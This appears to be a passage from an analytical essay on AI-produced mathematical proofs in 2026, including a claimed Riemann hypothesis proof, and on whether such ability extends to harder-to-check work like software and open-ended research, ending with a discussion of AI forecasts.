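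Nobody yet understands Alpöge's proof as a whole. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author does not fully understand. Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, appreciated the advance but said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be the "Move 37" of mathematics, referring to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts in 2016. But Go players could soon explain why Move 37 was good, which mathematicians cannot yet do for this proof.

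It is too early to say whether Claude built a new theory, which the Schneier essay found missing in August. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but his first impression was that the Riemann proof is completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge thinks that much of the code may prove unnecessary and that somebody could simplify the argument a good deal.

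### Transfer, or one checkable field?

These results go far beyond what followed Deep Blue. Within a few months, language models settled questions about plane geometry, polynomial maps, fluids, algorithms and prime numbers, a much wider range than chess.

It is harder to say whether olympiad skill transferred to research. That would require a before-and-after test of one model, but the companies used a succession of stronger models and had worked for over a year to improve their mathematics. They also spent heavily on each problem. The BBC report puts the computing cost of attempts on the Millennium problems at tens of millions of dollars. Separate training for contests and for research could explain success in both, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

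People also supplied a good deal of the direction in the best-documented cases.

| Result (2026) | Where the approach came from | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample, July | Not explained; Mathew suggested the problem | Routine algebra, then Lean |
| Euler blow-up with a smooth force, September | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force, September | The same forcing method, which reached OpenAI by a disputed route | Lean, though the code differs from the paper |
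| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October | Known ideas, some from Radziwiłł and Dunn | Number theorists worked through the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge chose the approach | Lean and several independent checkers |

An exact check matters even more in research than in contests, because there is no known solution to compare an answer with. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as an older, strictly literal style of computing, which is why mathematicians trust it to check the work of a statistical system. Very few other professions have such a checker. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

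Even within mathematics, no software can tell whether a question is worth asking. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean, told Roytburg in July that people had tried to get machines to pose questions and "they're abysmal". He said the questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. He noted that the Riemann hypothesis and Keller's Jacobian problem are named after the people who posed them. People also posed the problems behind all the famous results of 2026, most of them decades earlier. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that judging which questions and answers matter will become the scarce skill in mathematics.

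Buzzard's observation supports the view that the models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. But posing a question as good as Riemann's is a severe test of general intelligence, because hardly any people can do it. The observation may also soon be out of date. In the same interview, Buzzard said that AI could not yet construct a delicate 150-page proof, because models fill gaps in long arguments with plausible nonsense. Four months later, Claude and Alpöge had a proof of 17 million lines, and Lean had verified that it contained no such errors.

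Mathematics could also affect other fields directly. In December the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking codes. Eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that would withstand a quantum computer. In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi treats this as a case of AI gaining abilities nobody planned for. AI's role is not yet clear, and code-breaking is in any case a branch of mathematics in which a computer can check the answer.

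### Work that is harder to check

Software is an intermediate case because tests can show that a program runs correctly, but not that anyone wants it or that other programmers will be able to maintain it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and faster coding does not speed up that work by the same amount. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a company may write a program only for its own staff, but they are a better one than lines of code.

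*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), by Hao He and colleagues, compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. Programmers using Cursor added much more code in the first month, but the gain was gone after about two months. Warnings from automatic code-checking tools rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. The researchers think the added complexity is one reason the early gain in speed disappeared. The projects adopted Cursor in 2024 and early 2025, before any language model had reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard, so newer models may do better.

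Scientific research outside mathematics depends even more on judgement. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents on two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers were not public, so the agents could not have read them. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, including writing and running the experiments, but the researchers who had worked on the questions reviewed both results and rejected them. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended in much the same way.

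Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, the judges may have preferred their own way of answering, and both models are older than the ones that solved the autumn's mathematics problems. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. The agents managed the work where a computer can immediately check whether something runs, and fell short where an expert has to judge whether a finding is sound and worthwhile.

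A model can even become more intelligent but less useful. In December thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one user's opinion, but a test with a single right answer would miss the decline he describes.

The models do useful work in all these fields, so they are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. But their advantage over people shrinks as the work becomes harder to check.

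### What forecasters expected

Forecasters did not expect the mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, whether any further Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026, and they put the chance at 10%. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. One surprise does not discredit the 10% forecast, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten, but Tao's date was off by more than two decades.

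On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the expected date for the first "weakly general AI" became later between November 2025 and July 2026, while the models were passing one test after another. In late July, the combined forecast of about 1,800 people was 23 August 2028. The forecast for a stricter question about the first general AI system was October 2032. Both forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof.

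The terms of the question matter to any argument that the delay shows the milestones mean little. They require a single system to do four things. It must converse well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell people from machines. It must score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns are easy for people to interpret. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages. It must also learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

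None of the four tests involves olympiads or research, so a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis without meeting any of them. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019, and hardly anyone has a reason to run a new model on the other three tests and publish the results. Forecasters therefore have to predict what AI will be able to do, when somebody will run the tests, and whether Metaculus will accept the evidence.

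A date like this also tends to move later just because time passes. If you think there is a 3% chance each month that someone will announce a qualifying system, an announcement is as likely as not within about 23 months. If eight months go by without one and you still put the monthly chance at 3%, your date is again 23 months away, eight months later than before, though your opinion of AI has not changed. To find out whether the milestones changed people's minds about general AI, you would have to ask the same forecasters, before and after the milestones, about tests that somebody actually runs.
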